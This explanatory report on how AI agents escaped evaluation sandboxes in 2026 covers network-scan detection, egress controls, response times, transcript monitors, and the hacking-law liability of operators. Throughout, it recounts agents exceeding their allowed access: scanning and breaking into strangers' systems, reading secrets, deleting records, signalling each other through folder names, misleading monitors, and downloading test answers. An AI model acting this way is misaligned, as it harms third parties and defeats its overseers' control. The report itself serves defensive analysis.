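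The operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a lead of eight failures instead of four. The chance of a false alarm in each test falls to about 1 in 65,000, and a scanner whose attempts all fail gets to try only four more addresses. The original test stops watching a host once it has cleared it, and an agent that begins by installing packages would soon be cleared. Since Irregular's incidents usually began hundreds of turns into a run, the operator should restart the test after every clearance. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the higher threshold is particularly useful in long runs. With 100 tests in one run, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 32% at a lead of four and 0.15% at a lead of eight.

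These calculations assume that outcomes are independent and that the 80% figure is right, but an agent may behave differently. Of the 33 hosts that the test wrongly flagged at the larger laboratory, 29 were web crawlers or proxies. An agent that browses the web resembles a crawler and will also follow dead links. Alsaleh and van Oorschot, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that machines and services on many networks come and go, so a connection may fail for innocent reasons. An operator should measure how often its own agents' first contacts fail before setting the threshold.

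Default-deny egress makes failed connections harder to interpret because the firewall refuses every unlisted destination, whether or not a machine exists there. In *Permission Denied*, agents that met refusals often tried one package source after another, and four refused sites in a row would set off the original alarm. Other log fields can help distinguish these attempts from a scan. A refused request for a named site on port 443 often means that the allowlist lacks an entry, while attempts on a series of numeric addresses at port 22 look much more like a scan. The operator could check refused numeric addresses for scans separately and send refused names to whoever maintains the allowlist.

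A failure from the other machine also provides some information. Jung and colleagues suggest giving more weight to unanswered attempts than to rejected ones, because a service that rejects a connection may only be temporarily down.

### Slow scans and other ways to stay below the threshold

Detectors that count connections within a fixed period miss slow scans. Under the settings that Jung and colleagues tested, Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, flagged a source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds, so a slower scanner could avoid detection. Google Cloud's detector for AI agents also checks for scanning over short intervals. The sequential test counts attempts however far apart they are. An agent that tried one new host an hour would set off the original alarm after three hours, provided the operator had kept its history. But the test missed 11 hosts infected with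 worms because they had tried too few addresses that day for it to reach a decision.

A scanner can also hide its failures among successful connections. Default-deny egress limits this, because only first contacts count and an agent can succeed only at permitted destinations. With four hosts on the allowlist, it can have at most four successes. An open network has no such limit, and a scan of known web servers might produce very few failures. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) describes a complementary test of how quickly a host contacts new destinations.

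The original test also counts only addresses, so it misses a scan of many ports on one machine unless the operator counts each combination of address and port as a new destination. And it is applied to each source separately, so 1,000 agents that each tried three hosts would not trigger an alarm. An outsider might see only a few of these attempts, but the operator can add them up from the records of all its runs.

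OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research network. A simple tripwire would be an internal address that no task needs, where any connection would justify an alert without any statistical analysis.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Except for the cases in Australia and Philadelphia, all the dates below come from the organisations that ran the agents.

| Activity | When somebody noticed | What happened to the runs |
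|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over the package mirror, 26 June | 27 June, port-sweep alert | Continued |
| OpenAI agents get back online, 8 July | 19 July, alert about unusual identity requests | Responders began stopping them after 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Agents in AISI's test target outsiders, from 25 July | 28 July, alert about data leaving through Tor | All stopped within an hour |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | 24 July, transcript review | Already over |
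| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | August, preparation of transcripts for METR | Already over |
| OpenAI agents enter the Medicare portal, June | Months later | Already over |
| Claude submits a false tip in Philadelphia, 18 July | 28 September, internal review | Already over |

AISI responded fastest once it had an alert, but by then its agents had been active for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed for that evaluation, so the alert came from its general security monitoring. The alert also depended on the agent's decision to use Tor, and ordinary web traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

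OpenAI's July alert came eleven and a half days after its agents had got back online. They first visited a public bug-tracking page, through a mirror server meant for fetching software packages. OpenAI could later date this visit to the minute, so it evidently had some record of it. An alert for any connection from the mirror to a site other than a package registry might have caught the visit at once. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July.

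The companies in Anthropic's first three incidents had noticed nothing, so an operator can't rely on complaints to learn what its agents have done. PyPI, though, removed Claude's malicious package long before Anthropic knew about it.

### When to stop a run, and who decides

The alert of 27 June was early and accurate. OpenAI's responders traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the mirror to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Two weeks later, agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server.

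An internal team had also observed disallowed internet access in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board's existence and significance when the mirror failed in early July. Despite the available information, no one with the authority to stop the evaluation had done so. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

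The delay in responding on 19 July also did harm. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents were reading stored secrets, and by 15:59 they controlled the machine that hosted the mirror. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. An automatic pause at the time of the alert could have stopped the agents before they read the secrets or took control of the machine.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the teams it pages cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which would probably have changed the decision in June. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown in case nobody responds.

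An hour is still far too long for a port scan, because an agent making 100 attempts a second could make 360,000 in that time. The detector should therefore cut off the run's network access automatically and then page someone. A false alarm does little harm, because the operator can pause the sandbox and resume it later. LBL, the larger of the two laboratories in the 2004 study, already blocked scanners automatically. It reported that attackers usually got into a local machine within hours when the blocking failed, compared with days or weeks when it worked.

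A short written rule for a coding agent could require the gateway to block all of a run's traffic if its failed connections to new numeric addresses outnumber its successful ones by eight. A named person who is not waiting for the run's results would then have to explain the connections before restoring access. Knowing which task caused the traffic should not count as an explanation, since OpenAI's staff knew that in June. The operator should also check how its tools rank such alerts, because Google Cloud's default rating of low severity is too low for an agent that never needs to scan.

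### What transcripts can and cannot replace

Anthropic had to reconstruct its incidents mainly from transcripts. Its first search missed the January case because it relied on an AI agent to find relevant material. According to the September assessment, a wider search first checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that this stage flagged.

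The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that few other developers could run a search this large. Most operators wouldn't need to if they had good egress logs. The first stage of Anthropic's search looked for indirect signs of activity that a network log records directly. For a run that should have been offline, one query for successful outside connections would have been enough. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. When an outside firm runs the environment, the contract should specify who checks its logs and how soon.

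Before the incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its August update describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, aggressive probing and unexpected internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, although it built them knowing what that behaviour looked like.

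Other transcript monitors were less reliable. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor from Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews an agent's actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by the research model that scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Anthropic thinks this may be because that transcript looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the monitor had instructions not to block. The offline monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled would have caught the research model, but probably only because the model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. When the monitor saw just the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged nothing, perhaps because the transcript alone shows little sign of harm.

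Irregular says that most monitoring tools flag the attacks a model is supposed to make, so alerts about real targets are easy to miss. A network log separates the two much more clearly, because attacks on simulated and real servers go to different addresses even if the commands are identical. Contact with 9,000 outside addresses is conspicuous whatever explanation the model gives. The log also records connections that never appear in a transcript, such as those a script opens in the background after the model has moved on.

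A transcript shows what the agent was trying to do, which a network log cannot. A network log can also miss the final destination of indirect requests. When OpenAI's agents went through the mirror, a log at the sandbox would have shown only permitted connections to the mirror. Some of their requests then passed through public web-testing and screenshot services, so even the mirror's outbound log would not necessarily have named the final destination. An operator therefore needs request logs, including the paths requested, from every service its agents may use. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents wrote messages to each other in folder names on the mirror, where a log of addresses and ports would have shown only ordinary traffic.

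## How should access be set when the agent's work needs the open internet?

An allowlist works only if somebody can name the destinations before the agent starts. That is often impossible for a research agent, because the first pages it reads determine which sites it needs next. An agent that tests a client's defences has to attack machines that wouldn't be on a list of package sources. Evaluators who measure how much a model could help a criminal may want to give the model access to the whole internet, because a criminal would have it. Research and client testing can both be done under fairly tight rules, but specialists disagree about how much access capability tests need.

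### Research across unknown sites

A research agent needs the contents of web pages but doesn't have to connect to the sites itself. The operator can give its sandbox no network route and run a fetching service outside it that retrieves pages on request. When the agent submits a web address, the service checks it against its rules, looks up the site's IP address, and refuses private and metadata addresses. It then sends its own GET request and returns the page's text. An ordinary port scanner can't use such a service.

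The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommends denying connectivity by default where possible and using allowlists or "service-aware proxies" for the connections an agent needs. A fetching service is a strict form of such a proxy. These settings are illustrative:

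| Limit | Setting | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Method | GET only, with no headers, cookies or attached data chosen by the agent | Most logins, uploads and form submissions |
| Destination | Names only, ports 80 and 443 | Sweeps of numeric addresses |
| New sites | 30 an hour | Sweeps across many named sites |
| Rate | One request every two seconds | Overloading a site |
| Length of web address | 200 characters, checked again after each redirect | Large amounts of data leaving in addresses |
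| Page size | 5 megabytes | Bulk downloads |

At 30 new sites an hour, an agent would take 300 hours to contact 9,000 sites, compared with 90 seconds for the scan in the earlier example. The limits are much less effective against leaks. An agent could still send 1,800 requests an hour with up to 200 characters in each, or 360,000 characters in total, and many access keys are short enough to fit in a single request. An agent that handles secrets therefore shouldn't have live fetching, even with these limits.

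A read-only request can also do harm if the receiving server is badly built. In the university case that Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Mythos Preview found a script that returned any file requested, including its own code. The model read that code and found a flaw that let it run commands. A fetching service might well have allowed the model to read the code, and perhaps to run commands too if the flaw accepted them in a web address. Access tokens like those that Mythos 5 reused present a similar problem, because banning custom headers blocks tokens sent in headers but not those that a site accepts as part of the address.

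The service has to repeat its checks after each redirect because a short link, like those that Anthropic's models used, can lead to a long address or a private one. Anthropic has since updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's automatic checks blocked all the known cases when tested. This result is useful, but it doesn't show how the checks would handle a new workaround.

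Live fetching also leaves the operator's address in the logs of the sites it contacts. A cache avoids this if it serves only stored pages and never contacts a site to fetch a missing page. Under the same condition, an agent can't use the cache to send data out. OpenAI has adopted cached content for its high-risk workloads. However, stored pages may be missing or out of date. A reasonable compromise is to try the cache first and allow live fetching only for agents that hold no secrets.

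### Testing a client's systems

Companies already define access for security tests through rules of engagement, an agreement between a penetration tester and a client on what the tester may do. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists the usual terms: targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, a duty to notify the client if the tester encounters production data, and rules for keeping and destroying evidence. An agent's operator should turn as many of these terms as possible into network rules.

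Suppose a client asks for a test of 64 addresses but wants its payment server excluded. The last column shows the order in which the firewall applies its rules.

| Term | Example | Egress control |
|---|---|---|
| Written permission | Agreement T-118, signed by someone entitled to authorise the test | Operator loads no rule without this reference |
| Excluded system | 192.0.2.20 | 1. Refuse this address |
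| Targets | 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.63 | 2. Permit these addresses, all TCP ports, at most 50 new connections a second |
| Test window | 14 December 2026, 18:00, to 15 December, 02:00 UTC | Rule 2 starts and expires at these times; the firewall then closes open connections |
| Source address | 203.0.113.50, announced to the client in advance | Gateway uses this address for the test and for nothing else |
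| Stop contacts | One named person at each company, reachable throughout | One command removes rule 2 and closes open connections |
| Everything else | Suppliers, other companies, the public internet | 3. Refuse and alert |

Listing targets by address prevents a repeat of the name collision in Irregular's test. If the client's website shares an address with other companies' sites, web requests also have to go through a proxy that checks the name.

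The rate limit and the window determine how much the agent can test. Trying all 65,536 ports on 63 machines takes about 4.1 million attempts, or 23 hours at 50 a second, which is well over the eight-hour window. Trying 1,000 ports on each machine takes 21 minutes. The two companies should do this calculation before signing, or the tester will be tempted to ask for a higher rate halfway through the night.

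The stop contact needs a fast way to act, because the agent can open another 15,000 connections during a five-minute phone call. A dedicated source address helps because the client can block it at its own firewall without waiting for the operator. The NCSC also wants operators to be able to cut an agent's communication with the infrastructure that runs its model. Cutting that link prevents new commands, but the operator should also block the network to stop scripts that are already running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, recommends testing the shutdown procedure and using short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.

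If the agent needs to read about software flaws during the test, it should use a cache, because by then it may hold the client's passwords or data, which live requests could leak. If it finds a link to a supplier's system, rule 3 blocks the connection and the client's contact can decide whether to seek the supplier's permission.

The prompt should state the same limits. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase them as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. The operator should also keep a copy of the rules that were in force. According to SC Media's commentary, a correct scope is little help if the environment is wrong, and a client may need to know months later whether a fault affected its own test.

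### Why some evaluators want live access

Developers use capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a test that understates the model's abilities may lead them to release it with too few safeguards. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is "at times critical" because real attackers rely on the internet, so a scenario without it may not measure the intended danger. AISI enabled internet access on its cyber ranges for much the same reason, and to let agents download tools.

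The argument is sound within limits. A model in a bare sandbox can't look up a recently published flaw, fetch a program that exploits it or rent a server to receive stolen data, as an attacker can. Its failure there is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with those abilities.

But much of this work doesn't require the open internet, because a mirror can supply tools and a cache can supply documentation. Most of what AISI's agents did to outsiders involved sending something, such as code, messages or files. Read-only access would have blocked most of these actions while still allowing the downloads AISI wanted. Simulated services could stand in for the rest. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte* reports a proposal by Ava Callegari to proceed in stages, from simulated networks and copies of services to monitored environments with approved destinations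 and decoy data. Agents would use outside systems only in exceptional cases, with explicit lists of destinations and human approval.

Live internet access can also make a test less accurate. Kimi K3 and the agents in *Avalon-M1* used it to download answers, which raised their scores without showing that they could do the work. An evaluator comparing scores with and without the internet could easily mistake the increase for the effect of a more realistic test.

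The incidents in Irregular's environments are no evidence that internet access was worth the risk, because nobody had chosen to allow it for those tests. *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributes the access to isolation controls that were not configured, a mistake he says the company corrected the same day. His account makes a configuration error more likely than a deliberate setting that Anthropic misunderstood, though Irregular's earlier post also mentions the need to agree with customers on how each test is set up.

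### How the rules changed after July

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts. By 31 August it had resumed internal and external evaluations under new rules. By default, a cyber evaluation now runs in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's interface, and the access keys for that interface are kept outside the sandbox. Someone must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

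Partners must also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing its configuration and then by trying to escape. They instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. This test runs offline under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. During the evaluation itself, a monitor given the permitted scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model exceeds that scope.

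Anthropic considers each exception for internet access individually. For pre-release models, it works with the evaluator to determine whether a run that leaves its scope can be reliably detected and halted. AISI's new rule concerns whether a test needs access at all. An evaluator should consider both questions, because a test with a good reason for live access may still be too dangerous to run, and reliable monitoring doesn't justify opening a connection that the test doesn't need.

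Partners must also confirm that each challenge is solvable. This may conflict with Irregular's methods. According to The Indian Express, Irregular sometimes gives models an impossible task and scores the techniques they try. Such a test may be informative, but it creates the conditions in which agents have targeted outsiders, so it is poorly suited to live internet access.

Anthropic's October suspension of live internet access goes further because it also covers internal evaluations unrelated to hacking. The company dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. The suspension is meant to be temporary, so it doesn't imply that live tests are never worthwhile.

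AISI is less restrictive. It is building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, hoping to keep them realistic, and adding monitors that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. It has not said which destinations or methods the controls will permit. Allowing downloads and blocking uploads would fit its stated needs, but if agents could still write to GitHub, they could repeat much of what happened in July.

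In August, OpenAI also promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how it sets stop conditions. Irregular promised a white paper on access standards, and OpenAI planned to contribute to it. Irregular does not appear to have published the paper by early December.

### Official guidance and the scientists' letter

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It recommends a strict allowlist "where possible", with any necessary access going through a monitored gateway, and advises operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators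 should check the allowlist, logs and shutdown mechanism before restarting agents after an incident, and should resume only if senior leaders accept the risk.

Under "where possible", the tester decides the disputed cases. FinanzNachrichten's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They* reports on a stricter letter, published three days earlier, in which 463 AI experts from 34 countries asked organisations to begin by air-gapping models capable of cyberattacks (isolating them from outside networks). An international body would then standardise safer ways to give them access. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. That view is compatible with keeping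 models offline by default, which is itself an engineering measure.

### What would show how much realism is lost

AISI's incident report and Irregular's post both argue that internet access makes tests more realistic, but neither gives a figure for how much it changes the results. An experiment could measure this by giving the same model the same tasks and budget under several conditions:

| Condition | What the agent can reach |
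|---|---|
| Bare offline | The simulated targets |
| Stocked offline | The targets, a tool mirror, stored web pages and simulated outside services |
| Read-only | The same, plus live pages through a fetching service |
| Open | The whole internet |

If agents succeeded about as often in stocked offline runs as in open ones, evaluators would have little reason to accept the risk of live access. If agents did much worse offline, the read-only runs would help evaluators tell whether they lacked current information or needed to send something. Evaluators would have to exclude successes that came from a published answer and keep agents from sharing notes between runs, as some agents did in AISI's test.

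The number of runs matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 385 per condition. Irregular usually runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, so this is affordable. AISI had only 43 runs of Mythos 5, spread over two ranges. Even if it repeated all 43 offline, it could reliably detect only a gap of nearly 30 percentage points.

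Testing agents with open internet access carries the risk that the experiment is meant to help avoid, so evaluators should start with the transcripts they already have. For each successful run with internet access, they could record what the agent used it for and whether a mirror, cache or simulated service could have supplied the same thing. They could then rerun those tasks offline with these substitutes. A live test would be worth considering only for tasks that agents still failed, and only if evaluators could not simulate what was missing.

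## Does an operator commit a crime when its agent scans or breaks into a system?

In 2026 agents broke into strangers' systems, copied credentials and, in one case, deleted records. A person who did this deliberately would probably face charges. An operator usually commits no hacking offence when its agent does it unprompted, because the offences depend on what a person intended or knew, and an agent is not a person in law. An operator that ordered the attack cannot argue that it lacked intent. Lawyers disagree about the cases in between, especially where the operator had reason to expect that its agent might break in.

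### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It covers practically any machine on the internet, including machines abroad whose use affects US commerce or communication. Four of its offences are particularly relevant to agents:

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind | Longest prison term for a first offence |
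|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Access without authorisation, or beyond it, that obtains information | Intent to access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | Knowledge of the sending, intent to damage | 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm |
| (a)(5)(B) | Unauthorised access that causes damage | Intent to access, recklessness about damage | 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm |
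| (a)(5)(C) | Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Intent to access | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year and damage to ten or more computers. Prison terms under (a)(5)(A) can be even longer if someone is seriously hurt or dies. An (a)(2) case is aggravated if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000. Attempts are also offences.

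The CFAA defines "damage" broadly: it covers anything that leaves data, software or a computer system less intact or less available. Deleting a company's records clearly qualifies, but copying them may not. Claude's malicious package ran on 15 systems, more than ten, but that number would count only if the code impaired them and a person had the required state of mind.

Under (a)(5)(B), a prosecutor must prove that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and recklessly caused damage as a result. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that a company could face exposure under this provision if it deliberately disables an AI's safeguards and keeps an outside network connection. But switching off a safeguard is weak evidence of intentional unauthorised access.

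### Authorisation after *Van Buren*

The CFAA does not define "without authorization". The leading case on its limits is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money. He had a valid login, and the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, although his purpose broke police policy. The court described a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either may or may not enter a computer or a particular area of it. It left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as gates, or contracts and written policies do too.

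Some of the 2026 cases would be easier to decide under this test than others. Claude Mythos Preview went through a closed gate, under almost any reading, when it exploited a flaw in a university's software to run its own commands. The false murder tip probably involved no unauthorised access, because anyone could use the form, though a false report may break other laws. The government data that Mythos 5 obtained without paying is a harder case, because the agencies' websites sent the access tokens to every visitor's browser. The fee was therefore arguably a policy rather than a barrier.

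### Why a bare port scan is usually a different matter

Servers on the public internet normally answer connection attempts from anyone, so it is hard to identify a restriction that a port scan bypassed, and doubtful whether the scan counts as "access" at all.

The best-known US decision is *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a civil dispute in a federal trial court in Georgia. A consultant had scanned a county's network, and a company working for the county brought a claim under the CFAA. The court found no damage because the scan had not impaired the network's integrity or availability. It also refused to count the time spent investigating the scan as damage.

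Operators should not rely too heavily on this decision, because it does not bind other courts and was decided on the question of damage, leaving open whether a scan can ever be access. In 2001 Congress added a definition of "loss" that includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence. This doesn't make a harmless scan a crime, since every grade of (a)(5) still requires damage, but investigation costs can now count towards the $5,000 threshold if there is another violation. A scan could also cause damage by overloading a fragile machine, and a scan made to find a machine to break into may be evidence of an attempt.

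### Sections 1 and 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, adds that the computer performing the function can be the defendant's own, and that recklessness about permission is not enough.

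The offence therefore doesn't require a successful break-in. A person who starts a scan in order to find and enter a vulnerable server may commit it as soon as the first packet leaves, even if every port is closed. Someone who only wants to count web servers has a much better defence, though not a certain one. The Act's definition of securing access includes using a program, and a prosecutor might argue that making a stranger's server reply amounts to that.

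Under section 17 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control it and doesn't have consent from someone who is. An evaluator's permission to attack a fictional company therefore doesn't cover a real company with the same name. But staff who sincerely believe that the target is simulated don't know that the access is unauthorised, so they don't commit the section 1 offence, which requires that knowledge.

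The Crown Prosecution Service discusses two English cases about permission and intermediaries. In *Allison*, an employee passed on customers' account data that she knew she was not allowed to view. The House of Lords held that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of her authority. In *Bignell*, two police officers had a computer operator look up information for their private use. The Lords later explained that the officers committed no section 1 offence because the computer operator was entitled to answer such requests. An AI operator could not safely rely on *Bignell* to argue that it merely made a request to an agent, because the police computer operator was authorised to use that computer, while nobody has authorised the agent to enter a stranger's server.

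Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about impairing it, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Doing an act includes causing it to be done, so the section can apply to an operator whose agent carries out the act. The intention or recklessness need not concern any particular computer, so it is no defence that the agent picked the target. As in the CFAA, recklessness about the harm is enough, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised. Section 3ZA, which covers serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, has the same knowledge requirement and a maximum of life imprisonment in the gravest cases.

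These UK offences can apply if either the accused or the target computer is in the country. An agent that picks its own targets could therefore expose its operator to several countries' laws in one scan.

### Is it an offence to supply the tools?

Section 3A of the UK Act makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending it to be used for computer misuse. It is also an offence to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way, or to obtain one in order to commit such an offence. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, possession alone is not enough. To judge whether misuse was likely, prosecutors consider whether the program was developed solely for offending, is sold through legitimate channels, and has many lawful users.

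Leaving Nmap in a sandbox image is unlikely to be an offence in itself, because security staff commonly use it. An offence is more likely if the code was written to break into a particular stranger's website. If the agent wrote that code without being asked, a prosecutor would still have to show that a person had the necessary intention or belief. The CFAA contains no general offence of making or owning hacking tools. Its nearest equivalent prohibits trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud.

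### The EU minimum and a Finnish conviction

EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right, at least where the offender infringes a security measure and the case is not minor. A scan that only collects replies does not obviously infringe any security measure, and the directive does not require states to punish attempts at illegal access.

The directive sets only a minimum, and national law can go further. In 2003, ten years before the directive, Finland's Supreme Court treated a teenager's port scan of a bank's systems as an attempted computer break-in, although he had not got in. The case differs from *Moulton* less than it first appears, because it concerned an attempt, where the reason for the scan is central, while the American case concerned whether the scan had caused damage. A company that scans foreign addresses for an innocent purpose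 should be able to document that purpose.

### Whose state of mind counts?

Around the end of September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's July incident would read like a criminal indictment with a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who says he would not pursue a CFAA charge under the current statute.

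Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but replacing the agent with an employee also adds the missing element, a state of mind that a court can judge and, under some conditions, attribute to the company. An agent's written reasoning may look like a state of mind. For example, when Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 who had given it permission, it acknowledged that it had none. No established rule treats such text as the operator's knowledge, particularly if nobody at the operator read it before the attack.

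Other lawyers have reached similar conclusions. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's apparent intention to the company, according to *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubts that prosecutors could prove a model had legal intent, according to *Model AI OpenAI dan Anthropic Mulai Meretas Perusahaan Lain Tanpa Perintah Manusia* (JawaPos, 2026), an Indonesian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with experience of hacking cases, agrees that an agent can't be treated like a human for this purpose. He calls the model the company's tool and considers that a strong basis for a negligence claim. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that hacking law assumes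 a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act.

According to Johnson, the Justice Department has its own rule that it expects prosecutors to show the defendant knew, at the time of the access, why it was unauthorised. An operator that first learns of a break-in from the victim a month later would not normally meet that condition.

### Attributing a crime to a company

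A company can commit a crime, but normally only through people. US federal courts hold a company responsible if an employee commits an offence within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law has traditionally required the offender to be the company's "directing mind", usually a director or top executive. A 2023 Act extended this to senior managers for economic crimes, and the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, was written to extend it to them for all offences.

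Directive 2013/40 comes closest to treating poor containment as a crime by the company. It requires member states to make a company liable if poor supervision by one of its leaders allowed a person under the company's authority to commit one of the directive's offences for the company's benefit. But an agent isn't a "person", so even this rule requires a human offender.

A large operator's knowledge is spread among many employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a US appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. At OpenAI, one team had seen disallowed internet access in May, and on-call staff traced a port sweep to an evaluation in June. Adding up such facts could show that a company knew more than any one employee did. But the CFAA's access offences require an intention to enter a stranger's computer, which is much harder to establish by combining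 several people's partial knowledge.

### Four operators, one break-in

Suppose an agent tries port 443 on 9,000 strangers' servers, breaks into one, copies a database and deletes some records. The operator could be in any of these positions:

| Operator's position | Access offences: CFAA (a)(2), UK section 1 | Damage offences: CFAA (a)(5), UK section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the agent to find a weak server and take its data | Likely | Likely, if the operator also intended the deletion or was reckless about it |
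| Knew that stuck agents attack outsiders, and left the route open to save time | Doubtful | Doubtful, even with clear recklessness about damage |
| Never checked the container's network settings | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Used tested default-deny egress, which the agent defeated through an unknown flaw | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The simplest case is an operator ordering its agent to attack, because the operator intends the attack. Under US law, anyone who wilfully causes another to carry out a criminal act is punished as if they had done it directly. Under section 1, typing the instruction causes a computer to perform a function. It doesn't help the operator that the agent chose which server to attack.

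Ordering only a scan is less serious than ordering a break-in. The DN42 operator wanted a scan, and nothing in the published account suggests that he wanted a break-in. If his agent had then broken into a machine, he would have been responsible for ordering the scan, but his guilt for the break-in would have depended on what he foresaw.

Foresight is the most difficult of the four positions. An operator who expects that an agent might attack somebody does not necessarily want it to. English law allows a jury to find intention where a result was virtually certain and the defendant knew it, and a large operator could get close to that. Take the earlier illustrative rate of one attack per 1,000 blocked tasks. Over 10,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one attack is

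1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

An operator who knows this rate can be almost certain that one of its agents will attack a stranger, although it can't predict which agent or which stranger. Section 1 doesn't require a particular target, which helps the prosecution. But courts don't usually treat statistical certainty across many events as an intention to cause each one. A construction company that builds enough towers may be sure that somebody will die, but nobody would call that death intentional. A prosecution based on the size of a fleet would probably need more, such as evidence that the operator welcomed the results of the attacks.

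AISI's position in its July test lies somewhere between foresight and carelessness. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI had judged the risk acceptable, and misjudging a risk does not count as knowledge under section 1. Nothing published suggests that anyone there knew the agents would target outsiders.

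Plain carelessness is not enough for any of the offences in the table. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison works well for compensation claims, where carelessness can be enough, but much less well for the hacking offences.

In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI in some respects resembles an operator whose controls were defeated. It had limited the agents' network access, and nobody had instructed them to attack, as National Law Review's *AI Models Were Asked To Solve The Test* (2026) emphasises. However, the warnings OpenAI received before July make its position harder to defend.

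### After a first warning

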